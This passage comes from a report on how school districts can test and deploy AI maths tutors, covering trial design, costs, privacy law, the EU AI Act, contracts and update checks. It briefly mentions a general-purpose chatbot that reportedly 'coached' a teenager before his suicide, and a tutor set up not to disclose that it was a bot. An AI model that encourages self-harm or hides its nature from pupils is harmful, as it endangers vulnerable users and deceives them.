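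Testing more pupils in each school hardly helps. Even with unlimited pupils per school, a trial in the 100 schools could detect only effects of at least 0.15 SD, because the limit comes from how much schools differ. Earlier scores that predict outcomes better help much more. The calculation assumes that earlier scores explain half the differences both between schools and between pupils, but they may explain more of the differences between schools, because a school's average usually changes slowly from year to year. If they explained 80 percent of the differences between schools, 100 schools would be enough to detect an effect of 0.11 SD, and about 240 would be enough for 0.07 SD. A good test before the lottery is therefore one of the cheapest improvements a district can make. Dong and Maynard (2013) collect the formulas for other designs.

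### What a small pilot can tell a district

With 20 schools and the same assumptions, the smallest detectable effect is 0.36 SD. If the tutor's true effect is 0.07 SD, such a pilot has about an 8 percent chance of finding a significant gain. The estimate has to exceed 0.25 SD to be significant, so any significant gain would be at least three and a half times the true effect. A disappointing result would be equally weak evidence that the tutor doesn't work.

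Large trials often give imprecise results too. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 trials commissioned by the EEF and its American counterpart, with 1.2 million pupils between them. The average effect was 0.06 SD and the average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide. A typical interval therefore ran from about −0.09 to 0.21, which would fit either a harmful programme or a very good one. Camilla Nevill, the EEF's head of evaluation, reports in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis classed 40 percent of the estimates as uninformative. Experiments on chatbots are often smaller. The new studies listed in Walker and colleagues' review include some with samples of 22, 24 and 50.

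A pilot in a few schools is still worth running because it can show whether the accounts work, whether pupils ask the tutor anything, whether it gives away answers when they push, and whether the timetable leaves room for it. It can also provide the take-up figures needed for a larger trial. To measure effects on test scores, several districts could use the same tutor, the same kind of lottery and comparable tests, and pool their results. Five districts with 20 schools each would together give the same precision as one district with 100.

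### Drawing grades or pupils instead of schools

Oreopoulos and Low could detect much smaller effects with 18 schools than the formula for whole schools would suggest, because their lottery chose grades within each school. Pupils with and without Khanmigo shared a head teacher and a neighbourhood, so differences between schools did not affect the comparison. The estimate for a school year had a standard error of 0.035, so the smallest detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.035, or about 0.10 SD. With a lottery among 18 whole schools, it would have been about 0.38 SD on the assumptions above.

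This design also had weaknesses. Oreopoulos and Low had to leave out one school because staff had moved pupils between grades against the lottery. Pupils also moved up a grade each year, so by the second year a quarter of the comparison group had been in a Khanmigo grade the year before, which would hide part of any lasting gain. In most schools no teacher led remedial maths in both Khanmigo and comparison grades, which limits spillover. The researchers found no sign that comparison pupils did better in schools where more grades had the program, though they note that this test was weak.

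Drawing individual pupils needs the smallest sample. The correction for groups disappears, and detecting 0.07 SD takes

$$N = \frac{2.8^2 \times 4 \times 0.5}{0.07^2} = 3{,}200 \text{ pupils}.$$

The supplier can easily switch the tutor on for one pupil and off for the next. But the pupils will talk to each other, and a teacher who sees from the tutor's reports what its users got wrong may reteach it to the whole class. If pupils without the tutor pick up half the benefit, a true gain of 0.07 will look like 0.035, and a bigger sample won't correct the error.

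| Lottery among | Sample needed to detect 0.07 SD | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | About 525 schools, 31,500 pupils | Too few schools in one district |
| Grades within schools | About 35 schools like Tennessee's, over two years | Staff move pupils, and pupils change grade |
| Pupils within classes | 3,200 pupils | Pupils without the tutor benefit from it anyway |

Schools can test a single feature, such as having the tutor open by itself after a mistake, by assigning individual pupils at random. They have to assign whole classes, grades or schools at random to test a programme that changes the whole lesson, like the one in Sierra Leone, where pupils worked in pairs and the class discussed the results.

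### Separating the tutor from what comes with it

The Beijing laptops came with practice software, the Delhi software came with group teaching, and Khanmigo came with Khan Academy, so researchers could measure only the combined effect in each case. Buyers face the same problem when a company adds a chatbot to older software. Accelerate quotes EdReports, which reviews teaching materials, as saying that evidence for an established product rarely carries over to its new AI features.

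A district can run two lotteries in the same trial. Every school uses the same practice platform for the same number of minutes. The first lottery gives half the schools a coach who helps teachers plan lessons around the platform. The second gives the AI tutor to half the pupils, or half the grades, in every school. Comparing pupils with and without the tutor shows what its conversation adds to practice, and comparing schools with and without a coach shows what support for teachers adds. If the district has not yet bought the platform, it also needs some schools that carry on as usual, so that it can measure the effect of the platform itself.

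Crossing the lotteries in this way uses every pupil in both comparisons. Eedi's larger UK trial instead has four separate groups, so comparing any two uses only half the pupils, and the smallest detectable effect is about 1.4 times as large. But only one of the trial's two AI tutors gets information about a pupil's past work, so comparing their groups will show whether the extra data is useful, which a school worried about privacy would want to know.

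Crossed lotteries can also show whether the tutor works better with a coach, the central claim of people who think schools decide the result. Detecting a combined effect takes about four times as many pupils as detecting an average effect of the same size, but combinations can matter a lot. In the NUMI trial, according to Walker and colleagues, the AI tutor produced a significant gain on practised material only where the three-in-a-row rule applied, so a trial of the tutor without that rule would probably have found no gain.

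Tests should also account for teaching time. The programmes in Nigeria and Ghana gave their pupils extra hours, so their comparison groups should ideally have had extra hours of ordinary practice. A district that plans to replace part of a lesson with the tutor needs to test it that way, because software in Gujarat helped pupils when it was added to lessons and harmed their learning when it replaced them.

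### Which outcomes to use

Pupils should sit the main test without the tutor, because the Turkish pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 did better in practice but worse in the exam. The test should also come well after the tutoring, because in the UK trial tutoring's advantage over prewritten hints shrank from 28 percentage points to 10 within one sitting. An end-of-year exam is a reasonable minimum, and a repeat test after the summer holiday would be better. Barnard and colleagues say short-term gains from other programmes often fade, so they want researchers to measure end-of-year results and skills such as self-regulation.

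Someone other than the supplier should write the test. In Tennessee, the MAP test used to measure Khanmigo's gains was also used to choose the exercises, so the forthcoming state exam results will be a better check. A product's own scores are a poor substitute for an independent test. An evaluation of LitLab, an AI tool that listens to young children read and scores them, found that a reading rate built from its recordings correlated only moderately with the state test (0.52). According to Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026), a low score could come from a soft voice or a noisy room.

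An outside test can also be too hard. Mindspark's maths gains in Delhi did not show up in the schools' own exams because pupils had improved at work several grades below the exam's level. If many pupils are behind, the trial needs a test that adapts its difficulty or includes easier questions.

Homework completion and user satisfaction don't show whether pupils are learning. In one American experiment in Walker and colleagues' review, giving teachers AI summaries of their pupils' assignments led more pupils to start and finish them, but class scores did not rise. A short questionnaire on motivation is still worth adding, because harm can show up there first. When researchers gave teachers in Türkiye an AI tool for preparing materials, pupils became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them their teachers were using AI.

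### Recording what pupils did

Total use is easy to misread. Pupils in the Tennessee program averaged 1.7 chats a week with Khanmigo, but in a typical week about half of those who practised opened no chat at all. Oreopoulos and Low found out how little pupils relied on the tutor only by matching each message to the exercise it belonged to. Before it signs, a district should ask the supplier for records at that level, covering minutes of practice, skills mastered, mistakes, and whether a message followed each mistake.

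The dates of practice matter as well. Oreopoulos and Low counted practice only up to the last week before each test, since later practice could not have affected the score. Including the later practice would have lowered the estimated gain per hour by about a quarter.

Averages across schools can hide large differences in use. The Education Commission of the States reports that use often varies more between the best and worst schools in a single study than it does between studies. The schools that reached their targets had put the tool into the school day, had an adult on site to help teachers, and had planned for bad weather, tests and missing staff. The Commission also describes an Arizona district that bought a maths tool for pupils who needed extra help and now uses it most heavily in ordinary lessons. Researchers should therefore log which lessons the tool is used in and ask the comparison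 schools what they used instead.

A safer way to estimate the gain per hour than comparing heavy and light users in these logs is to use the lottery. The estimate is the difference in average scores between the lottery groups, divided by the difference in their average hours of use. The LitLab evaluation compared heavy and light users and found that scores rose with the time children spent reading aloud, up to about 33 minutes in total, and then levelled off. But children in the same class tended to practise for similar amounts of time, so the pattern may reflect their teachers.

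### Keeping every pupil in the count

Pupils in Tennessee left the remedial classes when their scores improved. Excluding them from the analysis because they no longer used the program would have removed the pupils it helped most.

Suppose a program group and a comparison group each have three pupils, who start at 30, 40 and 48 points, and any pupil who scores above 50 leaves the class. Without the program, nobody's score changes. The program adds 5 points to each score, giving 35, 45 and 53, and the third pupil leaves. The two who remain average 40, while the three comparison pupils average 39.3, so the program appears to have raised scores by 0.7 points instead of 5.

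Oreopoulos and Low avoided this with a rule they call "once in, always in". Pupils joined the study in the first term that their school scheduled them for remedial maths, and stayed in it even if they left the class. By the last of the five terms, 40 percent of the pupils in the analysis were no longer in remedial maths. If the researchers had dropped the pupils who left, the remaining Khanmigo pupils would have had starting scores 0.09 SD below those of the remaining comparison pupils, a statistically significant gap. Dropping them would hardly have changed the estimated gain in this trial, but the bias would be larger with a more effective program.

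Researchers should analyse pupils in the group they were first assigned to, even if they stop logging in, their parents opt out, or they move to another school in the district. This makes the measured effect smaller, but researchers can scale it up to estimate the effect on the pupils who took part.

### Fixing the plan in advance, but not the software

*Preregistration* means publishing the main outcomes and the method of analysis before seeing the results, so that readers can see any later changes. The LitLab researchers had planned to use scores for separate reading skills, but these differ by grade, so they switched to the overall score to combine grades. All nine estimates on the planned outcomes were positive, but none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without the registered plan, readers would have seen only the clear gain on the overall score.

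Registration also covers which schools and terms to leave out. Oreopoulos and Low said in advance that they would omit autumn 2024, when the district was changing tests. They later reconstructed the original groups at the school where staff had moved pupils and added it back to the analysis, which raised the estimated gain per term only from 0.040 to 0.043 SD.

Software is harder to keep unchanged during a trial. When Khan Academy changed how Khanmigo opened partway through the Tennessee trial, the researchers could not tell whether this affected test scores, because the estimates for single terms were too imprecise. A school can ask the supplier to freeze the tutor for the length of the trial, though it may not want to go without a better version for a year. Alternatively, it can accept updates, keep a dated list of them that includes changes to the underlying model, and ask the supplier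 to release big ones to a random half of pupils first. The trial then measures the effect of the subscription as schools receive it, including updates, and comparing the two halves shows the effect of each big update.

Before the result is known, whoever pays for the trial should commit to publishing it. If districts publicise only statistically significant gains, the published gains from 20-school pilots of a tutor whose true effect is 0.07 SD would be above 0.25 SD.

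### Following pupils for years

It is not yet known whether gains from AI tutors last for years, but a government can find out cheaply. In Peru, Cueto and colleagues followed 531 schools for ten years, mostly by linking the original lottery to records the government already kept.

A district can do the same if it keeps the list of which schools or pupils the lottery chose, with identifiers that match its exam records, and gets legal permission at the start to link the two. Companies change their products and sometimes go bankrupt, so the district should hold these records itself.

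### Cost per unit of learning

A trial that measures learning should also measure money. The useful figure is the extra cost of the tutor group over the comparison group, divided by the extra learning:

$$\text{cost per 0.1 SD} = 0.1 \times \frac{\text{cost per tutor pupil} - \text{cost per comparison pupil}}{\text{effect in SD}}.$$

The cost-effectiveness calculation has to use the intent-to-treat effect, because the district pays for every pupil, including those who don't use the tutor. The Tennessee figure of about $25 per 0.1 SD includes only the cost of the licence, since both groups had staffed remedial classes.

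A district without such classes would have to create them. Paying an adult $40 an hour to supervise six pupils for half an hour on 180 days would cost $3,600, or $600 a pupil. If the effect were the same, each 0.1 SD would cost about $1,000, twice the estimate for intensive human tutoring. The true figure would probably be lower, because pupils who previously had no extra class should gain more than pupils who swapped one kind of remedial work for another. But the district cannot expect Tennessee's price without similar staffing. It should also count the cost of help that came from the researchers. Oreopoulos and Low warn that support from a research partnership may not exist elsewhere, and a national programme would have to pay for monitors like those in Sierra Leone's schools.

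A single cost figure does not show the uncertainty in the effect. In Tennessee, the interval for the yearly gain runs from just below zero to 0.13 SD, so a gain of 0.1 SD could cost as little as about $11.50, or the money could have bought no gain.

### Accelerate's evaluations

For its 2025–26 evaluations, Accelerate chose products that schools already used and paired each with independent researchers. The University of Maryland lists ten products in the 2025 round of grants, including LitLab, Quill, Goblins, Third Space Learning and Varsity Tutors. The studies compare pupils who used a tool with similar pupils who did not. That design meets the second tier of federal evidence rules, which does not require random assignment.

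Accelerate published the LitLab result in November 2026. Eighteen teachers at nine Arkansas elementary schools volunteered, and children used the tool from 7 January until state testing began on 14 April if their families agreed. The researchers matched 208 of these children with 202 similar ones in other classrooms. The LitLab children scored 0.38 SD higher (interval 0.15 to 0.60) on the state reading test, which neither LitLab nor the researchers had written.

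This is a large gain for a tool that the median child used for 255 minutes, about half the planned time. It equals roughly 0.09 SD an hour, at least three times the hourly gain from Mindspark in Delhi. Young readers may progress faster than teenagers do in maths, but even in studies of reading technology the average effect is about 0.16 SD. The researchers wrote that the result "warrants scrutiny before it warrants confidence".

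The study shares some weaknesses with the laptop studies. Volunteer teachers may teach reading better, and families who opt in may read more at home. The only earlier score available classed children as "ready" or "at risk", so two matched children could have started at very different reading levels. The analysis also left out about 27 percent of the LitLab children because they had no close match. A lottery would have dealt with the first two problems. The researchers could have randomly chosen nine of the 18 volunteer teachers to start in January and let the others start after the April test. With so few classes, the confidence interval would have been wide, but the estimate would have been unbiased.

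Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* describes a planned randomized trial intended to meet the top federal tier of evidence.

### Are trials too slow for AI?

Barnard and colleagues point out that AI tools change faster than researchers can publish. No school would now choose the GPT-4 that Turkish pupils used in 2023.

However, research has sped up. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist David Deming (2026) reports that he could find only a few good studies of AI in education in January 2026, but had read more than 75 by November, most of them randomized. A phase-in also adds little delay when the rollout would have taken a year anyway.

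A result about a model's accuracy can be out of date within months. Results about what pupils do when nobody makes them ask for help, or about software that takes time from a good lesson, tend to last longer because they depend more on schools and pupils. Laptop programmes produced similar findings in different countries over more than a decade. Better tutors may still change some of these results, so they need retesting.

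A large district can retest all the time. Suppose it gives an AI tutor to 105,000 pupils, as many as Miami-Dade has in its high schools, and leaves it off for a random 5 percent, choosing a new 5 percent each year. With earlier scores explaining half the variation, the smallest effect it could detect is

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.95 \times 0.05} \times \frac{0.5}{105{,}000}} \approx 0.03 \text{ SD}.$$

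Each year's exams would then measure the effect of the version pupils had used that year. Pupils without the tutor might borrow a friend's, which would make the tutor look less useful than it is. Because the groups change every year, this design cannot show long-run effects, and evidence on those will always come from an older version than the one on sale.

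## Safeguards for a school deployment

During a trial, researchers monitor the timetable and the logs. Once they leave, the district has to protect the lessons, the software and the supply. Good evidence supports protecting lesson time, and some evidence supports limits on the tutor giving answers, but the case for most other safeguards rests on past failures and common sense.

The most detailed official list is the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England. The department first issued the standards in January 2025 and extended them a year later to cover pupils' thinking and emotional development. They are guidance, not law, though many of them overlap with legal duties on data protection and online safety. The department's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025) tells school staff always to follow them. According to the slides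 *Generative AI in Education* (2026), officials drew on literature reviews, interviews with experts and discussions with over 1,000 pupils. That is a sensible way to develop standards, but it doesn't show that pupils learn more from products that meet them.

### Expanding in stages

Los Angeles planned its $1.3 billion iPad programme before it had results from the first schools, and South Korea demoted its AI textbooks after one semester. A district can guard against both buying too early and giving up too early by publishing, before the first school starts, what it will measure, when, and which results will lead to which decisions.

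The criteria for judging an AI tutor need different deadlines. If a tutor gives a pupil instructions for self-harm, the district should switch it off that afternoon. Low use shows up within weeks and is a reason to fix the timetable. Test scores take most of a school year to show an effect, so flat scores in December are no reason to cancel.

The argument for written criteria rests on reasoning, since nobody has compared districts with and without them. Expanding by lottery has better support, because it revealed the harm from Gujarat's maths software within half a school year.

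### Lesson time and a teacher who sees the work

Pupils mostly ignore a tutor they can use whenever they like. The remedy is to schedule fixed weekly lessons with it, replacing independent practice rather than teaching. The best evidence is from Uttar Pradesh, where a supervisor who protected the practice time raised use and maths scores. The supervisor also had other duties, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the timetable.

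Teachers also need to see what pupils are doing with the AI tutor. The Department for Education expects products to report how long each pupil used them and how often pupils asked the software to do their thinking for them. The evidence that such reports help on their own is weak, since AI summaries of pupils' assignments did not raise class scores. Reports probably help only if the teacher has time to act on them, for instance by sitting with pupils who asked for answers throughout the lesson.

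### Limits on giving answers

Under England's standards, an AI tutor should start with a hint or a partial step, ask the pupil to try, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Pupils should need a teacher's approval, or at least some extra effort, to switch to a mode that gives solutions freely.

In the Turkish trial, the tutor that withheld answers avoided most of the harm caused by the unrestricted chatbot. But Cao's college students learned more when they got the answer and an explanation straight after an attempt than when they got hints first. A tutor that keeps withholding the answer after a pupil has made a real attempt may therefore be too strict.

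Software cannot easily recognise a genuine attempt. A pupil can type any number to unlock the solution. Under the standards, products should also detect when pupils paste in text, but this check misses text that a pupil copies from a phone by hand.

Pupils' phones are the larger weakness, because an ordinary chatbot will do exercises that the tutor won't. A school can block other chatbots on its own devices during lessons, but not at home. In the Turkish trial, practice counted towards grades, which gave pupils a reason to copy. A school could remove that reason by grading only supervised work, though this is untested. There is modest evidence for NUMI's rule of three correct answers in a row when pupils also have an AI tutor.

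### Checks before and after every update

A supplier can replace the model behind a tutor overnight, and the new one may be better at maths but more likely to give a pupil the answer when they beg for it. The Department for Education expects suppliers to test every new version before release but does not set a pass mark. A district therefore needs its own fixed set of test conversations, some of which the supplier never sees. They should include pupils who demand the answer, make things up or lose patience. In the LearnLM trial, pupils' impatience led teachers to edit far more messages than factual errors did.

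Passing such a test proves less than it seems to. If a tutor gets through $n$ conversations without a failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 conversations, $p$ is about 1 percent. In a district where 10,000 pupils each have one conversation a week, that allows up to 100 failures a week. A district could accept that if the failures are answers given too soon, but not if they are advice on self-harm. For harmful content, the district also needs a filter that works during the conversation and a system that alerts an adult. England's standards call for both.

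Some alerts will be false alarms. Suppose that 10 of those 10,000 weekly conversations show real distress, and that the software catches nine of them but also flags 1 percent of the rest. The district gets about 109 alerts, of which nine are real. Across 15 schools, each school gets about seven alerts a week, which is manageable if it gives someone time to review them. After an update, staff should also read a random sample of real conversations, because pupils will try things that no test author thought of.

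No trial has tested these safeguards, but the reasoning for them is strong because the failure, a tutor giving the answer, is easy to observe.

### Age, time limits and attachment

Some pupils may come to treat a patient, friendly chatbot as a friend. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) mentions Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 after a chatbot had "coached" him. That chatbot was general-purpose, not a school tutor, but a pupil in distress may confide in a school tutor too.

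The Department for Education wants products to avoid human-like names and characters, so a tutor called Amira or Ed would probably need a new name. It also wants them to avoid flattery, phrases such as "I think", and any suggestion that a pupil should keep a secret. They should not draw pupils into talk about their feelings. When a pupil shows signs of distress, the product should direct them to human help and alert the school's safeguarding lead. Products should also have time limits that only a teacher or administrator can lift.

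These limits conflict with efforts to get pupils to use tutors more. If pupils ignored its product, a company would naturally add voice, memory and a likeable character. Time limits are less of a problem. A cap of 30 minutes a day would hardly have affected Tennessee's pupils, though New York's weekly cap for Edia is shorter than the practice time Khan Academy recommends for its own exercises.

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required that pupils be told they are talking to software (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). LearnLM's developers instructed it not to let British pupils know it was a bot, so a school in the EU probably could not copy that set-up. A New York State law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*), but it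 is aimed at companion chatbots and may not cover a maths tutor.

There is little evidence about what age pupils should start using AI tutors. Many rules set a minimum age of 13, but that age comes from privacy law, not from research on learning. There are few good trials with children under ten, and in one of them many children never opened the tutor. The youngest pupils would lose little by waiting for better evidence, because they can still use prewritten practice software.

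### Pupils' data

Students can mention family, health and friends in conversations with an AI tutor. AllHere's chatbot in Los Angeles and Amira's voice recordings have both raised privacy concerns.

In the US, the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Companies must also let parents see and delete the information, and may not demand more than an activity needs. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) extended the definition of personal information to biometric identifiers, which matters for tutors that analyse voices. Companies have had to comply with most of the changes since 22 April 2026. *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, adds that they must appoint a security coordinator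 and assess the risks every year.

Long-standing guidance from the Federal Trade Commission lets schools consent to educational software on parents' behalf. The Commission proposed adding this to the COPPA rule but held back because the Department of Education was planning to change its regulations on student records under another law, FERPA. A district that enrols its sixth-graders therefore relies on guidance, which regulators can change more easily than a rule. COPPA also covers only children under 13, so it may protect some pupils in a seventh-grade class but not others.

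States are filling the gaps. Echelman's *Tech companies are selling kids’ data* (2026) reports that a Californian law of September 2026 prohibits technology companies from using student data to train or develop AI models. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *AB 1159* describes a Californian bill meant to close a loophole under which a company could market a product to schools and still argue that the law did not cover it because the product was not designed for them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots this year, so a company selling nationally faces rules that vary by state. The simplest course for a district is to write the strictest terms into its contract and apply them to pupils of every age.

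Protecting pupils' privacy may reduce how much they learn, though nobody knows by how much, because Khanmigo's help improved slightly when it could see a pupil's recent answers. Developers also rely on pupils' conversations to improve a tutor. In England, a supplier needs permission to use pupils' original work for commercial product development, and a parent must give it if the pupil is under 18.

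The English standards call for full logs of what pupils type but also for storing as little data as possible. A workable compromise is to file the logs under code numbers, let only the district match numbers to names, and set a date for deleting the logs.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, including some used in education. These duties include risk management, data governance and human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a tutor that gives feedback and adjusts the difficulty of exercises is not high-risk, because it makes no decision about a pupil's future. It becomes high-risk if it reports on each unit and teachers use the reports to decide final grades.

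Using a tutor to place pupils in classes can also make it a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* lists as high-risk tools that recommend to teachers whether a pupil belongs in a beginner or an advanced class. A tutor can use its estimate of a pupil's level to choose the next exercise, but a school that used the same estimate to assign pupils to remedial classes might be running a high-risk system. Keeping a tutor's data out of grades and placements avoids this and gives pupils less reason to game the tutor.

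The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for education by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities, which probably include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason for the delay was missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

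Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A voice tutor that judged from a pupil's tone whether she was bored would risk breaking the ban, while an alert about suicidal remarks should fall under the safety exception. Schools that use AI must also take steps to improve their staff's understanding of it, though the amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The Commission has also revised its advice for teachers, but the advice is not binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

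### Contracts

When AllHere furloughed its staff, the Los Angeles school district owned the chatbot but had nobody to supervise it. A district can limit the harm from such a collapse if its own staff know how to run the system and its contract requires the supplier to hand over pupils' records in a usable format and then delete its copies. The contract should also cap price rises, require notice before a change of model and let the district leave at the end of any school year. Before signing, the district should call a few of the supplier's customers.

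Paying per account leaves the district with all the risk of low use. At the $15 that Khanmigo cost in Tennessee, a district where 4.7 percent of pupils practise as recommended pays

$$\frac{15}{0.047} \approx \$320$$

for each of them. If it pays only for pupils who practised in most scheduled weeks, the supplier has a reason to help schools with the timetable. Paying by the minute would be a mistake, because it rewards software that keeps pupils talking, which England's standards tell suppliers not to build.

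If payment depended on test results, luck would decide many of the payments because one district's estimate is so imprecise, even though this approach sounds fairer. Nobody will be able to judge for some years whether tying El Salvador's World Bank loan to results has helped.

Finally, independent researchers need access to message-level logs like those the Tennessee trial relied on. This term has the clearest evidence of its usefulness, while the evidence for the others comes from the AllHere and iPad cases.

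### Upkeep and lost connections

Devices break and connections fail, as they did in Peru and Sierra Leone. By the Honduran estimate, a laptop costs about five times as much per year as a Khanmigo licence, so a district that does not budget for replacements will have too few machines to run the tutor after a few years.

Every lesson also needs a version that works without a connection. Exercises with prewritten hints can be stored on the device, as the practice software was in Beijing. This is a reasonable substitute for the AI tutor, because most of the gain in Tennessee seems to have come from the practice, not the chat. Schools need paper copies too, because the new Californian laws let families opt out of school laptops.

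The programmes in Uttar Pradesh and Sierra Leone both had staff who kept the technology running, but neither trial separated the effect of this help from that of the rest of the programme. It is only a reasonable guess that an offline version would preserve the gains.

### A one-year plan for one district

Take an invented American district with 40 middle schools that is considering an AI maths tutor. It publishes this plan in August.

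| When | What the district does | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| August | Runs 300 test conversations and checks 1,000 replies for accuracy | No harmful reply, at most 3 answers given before an attempt, at most 5 factual errors |
| September–October | Pilots the tutor in 4 schools, in two half-hour lessons a week | 80% of planned lessons take place; pupils message the tutor in a third of the exercises where they make a mistake; every serious alert reaches a named adult the same day |
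| November–May | Uses a lottery to choose which grades get the tutor in the other 36 schools | On an unassisted test in January, the tutor grades are less than 0.10 SD behind |
| June | Compares the grades on the state exam | 0.05 SD or more ahead: expand. 0 to 0.05: repeat for a year. Behind: stop |

The pilot thresholds are judgements informed by results from Tennessee. Pupils there practised for less than a third of the scheduled time, and the median pupil messaged Khanmigo after 17 percent of mistakes, so a third of mistakes would be about double that rate. If the pilot falls short of the thresholds, the district fixes the timetable and postpones the lottery until the following September, because it would learn nothing new from testing an unused tutor in 36 schools.

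If the January and June estimates each have a standard error of 0.035 SD, which Tennessee achieved with half as many schools over two years, the January check would stop a harmless tutor only about once in 500 times. It would catch a true loss of 0.15 SD nine times in ten, but a loss of 0.07 SD only one time in five, so smaller losses would usually have to be detected in June.

The June thresholds would lead to these decisions:

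| True effect of the tutor | Expand | Repeat for a year | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.07 SD | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| None | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| Loss of 0.07 SD | Under 1% | 2% | 98% |

The district would rarely expand a harmful tutor or drop a useful one, but it would often need a second year to be sure that a tutor has no effect. If it had promised a bonus for reaching a measured effect of 0.05 SD, a supplier with a useless tutor would earn the bonus about one time in 12, and a supplier with a tutor as good as Khanmigo would miss it more than one time in four.

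The threshold of 0.05 SD is based on cost. At $15 a pupil, a gain of that size works out at $30 for each 0.1 SD, provided that the lessons and staff are already in place. A district that had to hire supervisors would need a much higher threshold.

The effect on the weakest third of pupils should be estimated separately, given the results in Sierra Leone. The standard error would be about 0.06, which is too large for a stopping rule, but a negative estimate would be a reason to give those pupils more teacher time in the second year. Pupils whose parents opt out work on paper and still count in the grade that the lottery assigned them to.

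If the district expands in September and the supplier changes the model in October, the tutor goes through the August checks again before any pupil uses the new version.
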